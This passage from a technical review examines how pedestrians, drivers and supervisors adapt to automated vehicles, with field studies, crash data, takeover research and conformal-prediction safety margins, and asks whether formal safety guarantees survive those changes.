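Early field observations found little change among pedestrians. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume and filmed 67 people who met the apparently empty car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People generally dealt with it smoothly, but had trouble when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. Nearly everyone was meeting such a car for the first time, so the study shows how people behave before they have learned anything.

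The European minibus trials lasted longer. Madigan and colleagues (2019) analyzed video of automated minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Where there was room, pedestrians and cyclists kept as far from the minibuses as they could. On narrow stretches, cyclists in particular rode close alongside the minibus instead of waiting for it to pass. Street layout explained much of the risky behavior. Women and older people were more cautious than men and younger people. These findings are consistent with reports that people stepped out in front of the minibuses on purpose, since only a few people may have done so.

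Experiments with displays on the outside of the car, which might light up to tell pedestrians that the car will stop, come closest to a test of learning. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people make 50 crossings each in a simulator that projected a street around them. In two of the crossings the display lit up but the car did not yield, and some participants stepped into the road anyway. A safety argument that assumes pedestrians watch the car itself would fail for these people. The experiment lasted a single session, and participants may have been less careful because they could not be hurt.

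Scarì and colleagues point out that automated cars in most pedestrian experiments follow a recorded path. Such a car does not respond when someone steps out, so participants cannot learn that stepping out makes a car stop. These experiments therefore can't measure that belief, which is the one that matters most for a car that always gives way.

### Obstruction on purpose

Some people try to stop or damage autonomous vehicles. In 2023, activists protesting against robotaxis in San Francisco disabled the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo car in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles set several on fire in June 2025.

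Children did something similar to a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Brščić and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, observed that children often persistently blocked its way, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. The team built a statistical model of when this happened, which the robot used to predict abuse and move toward adults in time to avoid it. In a test in the mall, this reduced the abuse.

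A developer should count these cases separately from everyday exploitation. A driver who cuts in wants to save time and would be happy if the automated car were not there. The activist wants the car to stop, and the children wanted a reaction. A penalty that delays someone by a few seconds would therefore do little to deter obstruction, and a child may enjoy it. Both exploitation and obstruction depend on knowing how the vehicle responds. Pedestrians who step out in front of a minibus for fun fall somewhere between the two.

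Exploitation and obstruction also threaten different parts of a safety argument. Exploitation changes the distribution of behavior, such as the share of cut-ins that are short, and a developer can track it from ordinary traffic data. Obstruction is rare and concentrated in particular places or periods of protest, so a fleet-wide average would hide it. It also often causes no collision. A robotaxi with a cone on its hood still meets its guarantee not to hit anyone, but it may be blocking an ambulance.

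### What the crash record shows

If people take more risks around automated cars, and some of those risks cause harm, it should eventually appear in crash records. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the most independent count so far. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American insurers' research body, supported the study.

Crash rates for autonomous and human-driven cars are hard to compare because companies had to report almost every contact to the US road safety agency, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer was yes or possibly for 159 of the 736 crashes. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million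 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Waymo car hits the car ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another car hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 77% lower | 55% to 88% lower |
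| Crash with a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Crash with a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

Dangerous cut-ins would show up mainly as sideswipes or as crashes in which the Waymo car hits the car ahead. Waymo cars have both kinds of crash much less often than human drivers do. Whatever the shorter gaps mean, they had not led to many collisions by the end of 2024.

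Crashes in which someone hits the automated car from behind have fallen the least among the common types. Waymo's own table of injury crashes, which runs to December 2025, lists 57 front-to-rear crashes against 102 expected from human drivers, a fall of 44 percent. Every other type fell by at least 69 percent. Front-to-rear crashes make up 51 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 16 percent of those expected from human drivers.

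The share of rear-end crashes can triple without anyone driving worse, because a careful car can avoid driving into others much more easily than it can stop others from driving into it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, explains that a type whose rate falls by more than the total also falls as a share of crashes. The rate of rear-end crashes fell by less than the total, so their share rose. Closer following may still have made the safety benefit smaller than it could have been, but 13 crashes are too few to tell. If there would have been ten without adaptation, the three extra crashes would look like chance.

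The crash rates also show no sign of growing harm over time. Waymo's rate fell from 2.44 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024 in San Francisco, and from 1.53 to 0.96 in Phoenix. The number of miles grew several times over in that period, giving residents more chances to learn. But the 2023 figure for San Francisco is based on six crashes, and Waymo kept changing its software and extending its service, which could have hidden an effect of adaptation.

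Waymo's later figures support the same conclusion. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, which found 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divides the crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of insurance claims, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury. These counts are much larger, but they come from the company or rely on its mileage.

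Waymo's cars have fewer injuries than human drivers partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the insurers' study had nobody inside. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a rate below that average doesn't make the cars safe in an absolute sense. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that other companies do not publish their driverless miles, so nobody can calculate their rates. People may have learned different things from those companies' cars.

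Reading crash reports one by one is not enough to measure whether people behave differently around automated cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews serious crashes individually and finds four in which fault seems mixed or unclear. In one, a teenager opened the door and got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard and ran over the teenager's foot. Such reports describe who hit whom, but seldom whether the other person knew the car was automated or expected it to stop.

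The crash record does not show that changed behavior has caused harm, although a small effect would not have shown up in it. It is even weaker evidence about whether an environment assumption still holds, because when a driver leaves less room than the proof assumes and the car brakes in time, there is no crash to record. A developer has to measure people's behavior directly to check the assumption.

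### Designing a study that can detect adaptation

#### The same places over time

The simplest useful design measures cut-ins on the same streets at launch and again some months later. Let A be the share of cut-ins ahead of automated cars that leave less than 5 meters, and H the same share ahead of human drivers. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two periods. An estimate of the change that is specific to automated cars is

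(A₂ − A₁) − (H₂ − H₁)

Suppose A rises from 9 to 14 percent and H from 14 to 16 percent. The estimate is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. Subtracting the change for human drivers removes influences that affect all cars alike, such as denser traffic.

A change in traffic that affects only one group can still distort the comparison. For example, more delivery vans may now use the lanes where automated cars drive, and van drivers may always have cut in closely. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the analyst should compare vans with vans, at similar speeds and with similar space ahead of the target car. Matching the space matters most for Waymo's cars because of their long following distance. If gaps are still shorter when the available space is the same, the following distance does not explain the difference.

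The developer should also keep the software unchanged between the two measurements, or at least record every change. An update that makes the car brake earlier could alter the gaps within a day, and the developer would mistake this reaction to a new situation for learning.

Subtracting H makes the estimate too small if people who get used to cutting in ahead of automated cars start doing the same to everyone, because H then rises too. Comparing the area with a similar neighborhood without automated cars would reveal this.

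#### New and experienced road users

A developer can also compare people who have often encountered its cars with people who have not. Waymo had driven 80.6 million driverless miles in Phoenix by March 2026 but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Comparing the two cities would confuse the effects of experience with those of local driving habits. It would be better to follow Atlanta from the start, or to introduce the service in different neighborhoods on different dates, and see whether behavior changes in each place after the cars arrive.

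Following individuals is harder. The American study of anti-lock brakes read license plates from bridges to identify cars, and a similar method could separate cars that pass every day from those that pass once. This collects data on people who have not agreed to take part, so it needs legal approval and a way to delete the plate numbers once the cars are sorted.

In a simulator, the same people can return for several sessions. These should be spread over weeks, because some effects of a machine on people fade with repetition. Chen and colleagues point out that drivers may go faster and keep shorter gaps from one drive to the next as they get used to the simulator, so a control group should drive the same number of sessions among ordinary cars only. People in virtual-reality headsets also see distances as, on average, about three quarters of their true size, so a simulator can show the direction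 of a change better than its size in meters.

#### Marked and unmarked vehicles

Zhao and colleagues' result suggests a third comparison. Varying the car's appearance while keeping its driving the same separates the effect of people's beliefs about automation from the effect of how the car drives.

| | Drives like the automated car | Drives like a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks automated** | Belief and driving style together | Belief alone |
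| **Looks ordinary** | Driving style alone | Baseline |

A car with a human driver and dummy sensors on the roof fills the upper right cell. The lower left cell is harder to fill because real sensors are difficult to hide, but a trained driver could imitate the automated car's distances and braking. Short gaps throughout the left column would mean that people are reacting to the car's movement, while short gaps throughout the top row would mean that they are acting on what they know or have heard. Repeating the comparison after a year would show whether the effect of appearance has grown, as it would if people were learning what to expect from automated cars.

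#### How many cut-ins

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 9.1 to 12 percent in cut-ins of less than 5 meters, a study needs about 1,750 cut-ins in each period. Alhuraish and colleagues' program detected about 11 an hour ahead of the Waymo car, so each period would take roughly 160 hours of driving. A large fleet records that much in a day, but the recordings should come from several weeks so that one unusual day doesn't determine the result. Subtracting the change for human drivers or separating the cut-ins by vehicle type requires more cut-ins.

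The company's cars can collect most of these data cheaply. Their sensors are most accurate close to the car, though, so measurements of cut-ins ahead of other vehicles may be less accurate. Fixed roadside cameras would measure behavior around the company's cars and other vehicles in the same way, and let a regulator or university check the company's figures.

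## Measuring change among the people who supervise the automation

Researchers know who is supervising an automated car, but they seldom know who is driving the car that cuts in front of it. They can therefore film the same supervisor for a month and check whether she watches the road less in week four than in week one. This makes evidence about supervisors closer to a real test of adaptation than most evidence about other road users, although the samples are small.

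### The supervisor inside the proof

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible. Its developer cannot prove that the software will handle every situation, so the safety argument relies on the driver to handle the rest. A contract might guarantee that the car stays in its lane and hits nothing, provided the driver notices any failure and takes over within 3 seconds. At 110 km/h, the car travels 92 meters in that time.

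The assumption has to specify when the 3 seconds begin. Some systems detect when they reach their limits and signal the driver to take over, so the 3 seconds can begin at the signal. Often there is no signal, because software that fails to detect a parked truck cannot warn the driver about it, and she has to see the danger herself.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and examined 6,206 in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off. A developer who timed these drivers from the switch-off would get negative takeover times. To check the assumption, she would have to find out when the danger first became visible, for example from the car's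 video.

The danger also continues briefly after the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it kept falling for about 1.2 seconds on average. Some of this follows from how Wang and Zhou selected the cases, since a car that is closing in gets closer until somebody brakes. But a proof that treats the car as safe from the moment the driver has control would still do so about a second too early.

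Takeover times also vary widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), whom Wang and Zhou cite, found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, with a long tail of slow responses. Drivers would presumably respond faster in an emergency, but whether a 3-second assumption holds depends on the slowest responses.

### What a small decline costs

Suppose that a fleet runs into 10,000 situations a year that the automation cannot handle, and that the proof assumes drivers take over within 3 seconds in 99 percent of them. If F is the number of situations and p the share of timely takeovers, the number of unhandled failures is

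F · (1 − p)

With p at 99 percent, this gives 100 unhandled failures a year. If p falls to 95 percent, it gives 500, five times as many. Some will cause no harm because the road happens to be empty, but the proof covers none of them.

The average takeover time would hardly reveal the change. Suppose it was 1.3 seconds at release. A year later, drivers respond as quickly as before in 96 percent of cases, but in the other 4 percent they are looking at a phone and need 10 seconds. About 5 percent of takeovers are now late, yet the average has risen to only 1.65 seconds, still well below the 3-second limit.

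A developer should therefore count late takeovers. In a sample of 300, she would expect 3 if the assumption still held and 15 if the share of timely takeovers had fallen to 95 percent. She also needs to know which drivers are late. If all drivers are late one time in twenty, the car probably gives people too little time or too little reason to watch. If a few drivers never watch and the others always do, she has to focus on those few drivers.

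### Why watching declines

Research on complacency gives a reason to expect such a decline. The US National Transportation Safety Board summarizes that research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Drawing on Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), the board says complacency typically arises when automation rarely fails.

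Each look at the road takes the driver a little effort, and she gains nothing from it while the automation works. If she drives for an hour a day and the automation needs her once in 100 hours, her watching proves useful about every three months. If engineers improve the automation so that it needs her once in 1,000 hours, she waits almost three years. Each uneventful trip adds to her trust, and she checks less often. This is reasonable from her position, because her checks find less than before, but a failure is just as dangerous when it comes.

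By 1982, Davies and Parasuraman had reported that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. According to the NTSB, complacency is weaker when the task is simple. The board also lists evidence of complacency from air traffic control, simulated industrial monitoring, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

Improving the automation can thus undo part of the benefit. If F falls from 10,000 to 1,000 a year while p falls from 99 to 90 percent, 100 failures a year still go unhandled. In Evans's formula for how people respond to safety measures, this would be an f of −1. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure how far p falls.

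### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored where she had been, so it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

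Uber had programmed the software to hold back braking for one second after it recognized an emergency that required hard braking. This prevented violent stops after false alarms and gave the operator time to take control. If the crash was unavoidable once the second had passed, the software did not apply maximum braking just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

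These decisions left the operator as the main protection against such a crash. The NTSB writes that Uber's strategy assumed an attentive operator who would recognize a hazard and take control in time. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

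The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and respond. The lower figure is measured from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, which left the operator 1.9 seconds to begin braking hard. A proof that allowed the operator 3 seconds from that point would have failed here even if she had responded within 3 seconds.

The NTSB concludes that the operator's long distraction was a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the company's test vehicles had traveled it about 50,000 times. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 and no reprimands. But the NTSB's report does not compare how closely she watched on her first trips and her later ones, so any decline in her attention is an inference. She also put the phone in place at the start of the trip,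 which suggests a decision more than a gradual lapse of attention. Both explanations could be true, since few people would decide to watch a television show in a car where they had to intervene every few minutes.

Uber could have found out, because a camera in each test vehicle filmed the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in the car, after a tablet made it easier for one person to record events. A second operator could have spotted the pedestrian or objected to the other operator's phone use. Uber had no corporate safety plan, so the assumption about the operator seems to have existed mainly in the design of the software.

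After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per vehicle. It installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two.

### Drivers followed for a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have followed ordinary drivers over time. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarizes two of their studies.

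In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan and colleagues report on 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, required them to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers compared, with and without the automation, how often people took both hands off the wheel or did something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone.

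| Group | Software | Change from weeks 1–2 to weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, 10 drivers | Original version | More distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist |
| B, 10 drivers | Improved steering support | More distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist |
| C, 9 drivers | Improved steering support and attention reminders | High from the start, with distraction over 30 percent of the time |

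Drivers in all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The increase in groups A and B is evidence of adaptation, because it comes from the same people in the same cars. Group C is harder to interpret because the researchers had begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways. These drivers may have become comfortable with the automation within days, or they may have been different from the start. Reagan said that the team could not attribute the differences between the groups to the software.

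Other field studies, including one by Dunn and colleagues (2021), link partial automation to more distraction. IIHS researchers report that drivers believe distracting activities are safer with the automation on, so part of the change may be risk compensation.

### Learning the rhythm of the reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), the other study, shows in more detail what people learn. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system monitored the driver's attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. When it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then added beeps. If the driver still didn't respond, it slowed the car down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

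The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders. They responded to 98 percent of them while the reminder was still silent. The table compares the drivers' first and last weeks. All its figures are model estimates except the number of lockouts.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
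| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of an escalated reminder | 15.6 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders. They let more reminders begin but ended them before they reached the unpleasant stages. They took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both week 1 and week 4, but by week 4 they took it off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. In the periods around silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share of time looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving.

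Whether this is better or worse depends on what the safety argument assumes. The total time in reminders hardly changed. Multiplying the rates by the average lengths gives about 16 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 in week 4. The long lapses, which would be most likely to break a 3-second assumption, became rarer. The short ones became more common, and the reminder counts understate the increase. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of reminders in week 1, when many reminders meant only that they had not moved the wheel enough. By week 4 this share had fallen to 43 percent. If those shares apply to all silent reminders, drivers with their hands off the wheel triggered roughly 50 reminders per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 190 in week 4.

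Fourteen drivers, twelve of them men, cannot represent the public. Only 9 escalated reminders occurred in week 4, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The participants were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, and Tesla updated the software several times during data collection. Mueller and colleagues analyzed only the periods around reminders, so they cannot say whether attention declined over whole trips. They also do not know whether the habits of week 4 would last. But the learning itself is not surprising, because Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019) had already observed that people develop an internal timer for such reminders after fairly brief exposure.

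### What driver monitoring can guarantee

Driver monitoring did bring some improvement, as drivers with Autopilot increasingly avoided its escalated stages. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter the most persistent misuse. A lockout also works on people who don't change their habits, because a driver who has lost access to the automation can't neglect to supervise it. The slowdown before a lockout is risky because it happens in moving traffic, so some carmakers add an emergency call. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within 2 seconds. The message may not have been clear to them.

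A monitor is an engineered part, so its maker can give a guarantee for it. The trouble is that this guarantee differs from the assumption the proof needs. The sensor in the Tesla could establish that something had turned the wheel slightly. The proof needs a driver who will notice a failure and respond within 3 seconds. People can satisfy the sensor without meeting the proof's assumption:

- In two thirds of the reminders, drivers nudged the wheel, and in 3 percent of the total they did it with a knee or another part of the body.
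- In 14 percent they turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which the system also accepted as a sign of attention.
- In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) with 103 people who used Tesla's automation, participants described the hands-on-wheel check as easy to get around. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, add that some users knowingly broke the rules while others misunderstood them.

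The sensor also made the opposite error. In about half of the silent reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers who get reminders while complying learn that a reminder means "move the wheel", and IIHS's president, David Harkey, remarked that they will then move it.

Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are harder to satisfy with a knee. They still can't tell what she is thinking, and a driver may learn to glance at the road often enough to keep the system quiet. Better sensing also doesn't remove the delay. If the monitor reacts after the driver has looked away for t seconds, and she needs r seconds to respond to it, the proof has to allow for

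t + r

In the Tesla study, drivers with their hands off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after a reminder. To keep the total within 3 seconds, the monitor would have to react after 0.4 seconds, so every glance at the speedometer would trigger a reminder. If it reacted after 2 seconds, the total would be 4.6 seconds, or 141 meters at 110 km/h, and slower drivers would need more. Drivers would probably respond faster to a loud alarm than to a silent icon, but the developer would have to measure their response times. When drivers don't have enough time to respond, the car must handle the situation itself.

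IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial driving automation in 2024. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, many vehicles did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take control, and many gave reminders that were too late or too weak. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders earlier, escalating faster and adapting the sequence to drivers who repeatedly ignore it, but they say this needs testing. A test would have to last weeks, because drivers need time to learn the rhythm of a new sequence, and a first-day comparison would measure how they respond before they have learned it.

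### Owners of supervised self-driving cars

The newest systems handle city streets as well as highways. TechSpot reported in 2026 that Tesla owners increasingly let the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software do their routine driving. The report is anecdotal, but owners who use the software this way would have far more uneventful miles to build trust than the volunteers in the month-long studies had.

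Wang and Zhou's recordings could help measure the result, because they contain 2,585 drives by 364 people, an average of seven each. Researchers could check whether the same person waits longer before taking over in later drives. They would have to watch for bias, because the data contain only takeovers that happened. A driver who grows complacent and stops watching takes over less often, so she contributes fewer cases, and the remaining cases come increasingly from people who still pay attention.

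Wang and Zhou offer a partial solution. They fitted a model of braking to how people drove after taking over, then applied it to the approach before the takeover. When the car closed in on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted for a human driver, a takeover was more likely. In principle, a developer could count the times when the car closes in faster than the model predicts and the driver does nothing. If that count rises as drivers gain experience, they have either come to trust the car's braking, perhaps rightly, or stopped watching. Video of the driver's eyes would help distinguish the two.

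### Safety drivers and remote staff

People who supervise automation for a living may adapt differently. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews by Chu and colleagues (2023) with 26 safety drivers, employees who sit in test vehicles. These drivers had learned where the software was weak. They took over early, braked or steered in anticipation, and shared advice with each other. The software apparently failed often enough to keep them alert, which fits the research on complacency.

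This adaptation makes the test drives safer but can bias the developer's failure data. If experienced safety drivers step in before a failure develops, the developer records fewer failures than the software would have had without them, and so underestimates F. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Stilgoe (2020), who observed that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. If a proof uses the failure rate from these drives but is applied to ordinary car owners instead of trained employees, its values for both F and p may be wrong.

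In a driverless taxi service, a supervisor in an office looks after several cars. If the cars have to call for help, she does not need to notice failures, but she does need to answer in time. Suppose each car needs one minute of help per hour, at random moments. When a car calls, she is already busy with another one about 3 percent of the time if she has three cars, 7 percent if she has five and 11 percent if she has eight. An assumption that she responds within seconds in 99 percent of cases would be false at all three levels, however attentive she is. The staffing drift described earlier would add to the delays, as would calls that come in together, for example during a storm.

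Remote supervisors can also become complacent about checking the actions a car proposes. After a thousand correct proposals, a supervisor may approve the next one without looking at the video. She would then respond faster while supervising less carefully, and a company that measures only speed would see this as progress. The company should also include some wrong proposals, in simulation or in training, and record how many she rejects in her first month and in her twelfth.

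## Testing whether the guarantee survives the change

Once a developer has measured or predicted a change in people's behavior, she has to find out whether the guarantee still holds. A rough check needs only two numbers. For a firmer answer, she can verify the car against everything people can physically do, or use statistics to set a safety margin that covers what most of them do.

### Risk per kilometer

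People put the car to the test whenever they do something it has to respond to, such as cutting in or stepping off the curb. The risk is how often they do this times how often the car then fails:

failures per km = tests per km × probability of failure per test

The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Tests per km | Failures per million tests | Failures per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
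| After adaptation | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

After adaptation, the car fails once every 500,000 km instead of once every 5 million, a tenfold increase in risk. A developer who only counted tests would find a 2.5-fold increase, and one who only studied how the car handles them would find a fourfold increase.

Failures per test can increase even if the software responds exactly as it did at release. Suppose the car collides only in cut-ins of less than 5 meters, and in 10 per million of those. If a tenth of all tests are such cut-ins, the car fails 1 test per million. If the share rises to 40 percent, it fails 4 per million. The developer should therefore do the calculation separately for easy and hard tests.

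A proof simplifies the calculation. As long as the car works as modeled, the proof rules out a collision in every test that satisfies the environment assumption, so the risk comes from the others:

failures per km = tests per km × share that violate the assumption × probability of failure in those

Adaptation can raise all three factors. The developer has to estimate the last one in simulation or on a test track, because the proof does not cover those tests. She can't wait for real failures, since at the release figures the fleet would have to drive 50 million km to produce ten.

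She can also calculate how much adaptation the safety argument can tolerate. Suppose it allows one failure per million kilometers. With 10 failures per million short cut-ins, the fleet can encounter up to 0.1 short cut-ins per kilometer, five times the 0.02 at release. She then only has to argue that a fivefold increase is implausible, or that her measurements would reveal it in time. This is easier to defend than a forecast of exactly how far people will adapt. This limit still depends on the failure rate for short cut-ins, which would rise if drivers also began to brake harder after cutting in.

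### Verifying against everything people can do

A developer could avoid predicting people by assuming only that they move within physical limits. The proof then has to cover a pedestrian who runs into the road at the worst possible moment.

Suppose a person stands s meters from the car's path and can move at w meters per second at most, so she can reach the path in s/w seconds. The car drives at speed v, responds in ρ seconds and brakes at b. When she starts to run, the car must either be close enough to pass before she arrives, within v·s/w meters, or far enough away to stop. No dangerous distance is left in between if

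v·ρ + v²/(2b) ≤ v·s/w

which gives

v ≤ 2b · (s/w − ρ)

The table uses a distance of 2 meters, a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². It leaves out the length of the car, so the true limits are lower.

| Fastest speed assumed for the person | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed at which the car can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m/s, a brisk walk | 1.05 seconds | 32 km/h |
| 3 m/s, a jog | 0.67 seconds | 10 km/h |
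| 12.4 m/s, the fastest runner in the IEEE group's review | 0.16 seconds | None |

With the last value, no speed would let the car pass someone standing 2 meters from its path. On a street with people on both sidewalks, it would not move. This is the freezing robot problem again, but here the proof causes it, even if no pedestrian takes advantage of the car.

In return, learning can't make the assumption out of date. Nothing a pedestrian learns about the car will let her run faster than 12.4 m/s, so the developer would never have to measure her habits. A limit of 3 m/s on pedestrian speed lets the car move, but the assumption then depends on habits again, because people who are confident that the car will stop may run more often.

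Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this kind of control "overly conservative" and add that planners that account for people's responses perform better but usually provide no safety guarantee. Computation is another obstacle. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain that methods that check every possible behavior are hard to apply to systems with learned components, and recommend statistical methods that check all but a small fraction.

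The worst-case approach is still practical for slow machines that respond quickly. By the same formula, a delivery robot that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² could travel at up to 12 km/h past someone able to jog into its path.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to calculate a margin that covers the next error with a chosen probability. Suppose the car predicts where a pedestrian will walk over the next five seconds. The error for that encounter is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions during those five seconds.

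She collects K such errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. To cover the next error with probability 1 − δ, she takes the error in position

(K + 1) · (1 − δ), rounded up

as the margin. With 99 errors and a target of 90 percent, this is the 90th smallest. If it is 0.6 meters, the car plans its route so that it keeps its usual minimum distance plus 0.6 meters from every predicted position.

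The method works because the next error, if nothing distinguishes it from the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The developer doesn't need to know why pedestrians walk as they do, and the guarantee holds even if the software predicts poorly, though the margin will be larger.

High targets need a lot of data. If the formula gives a position beyond the last error, there is no finite margin at all.

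| Target | Fewest past encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| All but one in a million | 999,999 |

The simulations that test these methods use targets of 85 or 90 percent, far less strict than the one failure in a million tests in the first calculation. An error larger than the margin does not always mean a collision, since the pedestrian may have walked away from the car. But a safety argument that relies on a 90 percent margin needs other evidence that the car is safe in the remaining 10 percent of encounters.

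The 90 percent is also an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky sample gives a margin that is too small. To be 95 percent sure of covering at least 90 percent of future encounters, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter rule, which with 1,000 errors means taking the 939th smallest instead of the 901st.

### Why a new policy breaks the margin

The argument about the 100 errors assumes that nothing distinguishes the next encounter from the earlier ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the errors would be just as likely in any other order. The assumption fails if the earlier encounters took place on other streets, in other weather or while the car followed a different policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car that used to drive slowly past a crossing and now accelerates. Data about pedestrians who crossed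 in front of the slow car do not represent pedestrians who meet the faster one.

The developer cannot easily avoid this, because the margin is part of the policy. A new margin changes how the car drives, which changes how pedestrians walk, which changes the prediction errors from which she calculated the margin. The safety method itself causes this policy-induced distribution shift, which Binny and Dixit (2025) call "endogenous distribution shift" in *Who Moved My Distribution?*

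Some methods correct the margin continuously as errors come in, but they generally guarantee only a long-run average. A car could exceed its margin in every encounter during the week after an update and still meet a 90 percent target over the year.

### An allowance for the change of policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues keep the guarantee through an update by adding an allowance to the measured margin. Their four-step derivation uses r for the old margin, q for the margin measured while the car was using r, and r′ for the new margin.

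1. Under the old policy, q covers the prediction errors with the chosen probability.
2. A change in the car's commands moves a person by at most β times the size of that change. Her prediction error therefore increases by at most the same amount, and the new margin must be at least q plus β times the change in commands.
3. The car's commands change by at most L for each meter of change in the margin.
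4. Multiplying the two gives the gain κ = β · L, so the new margin must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|

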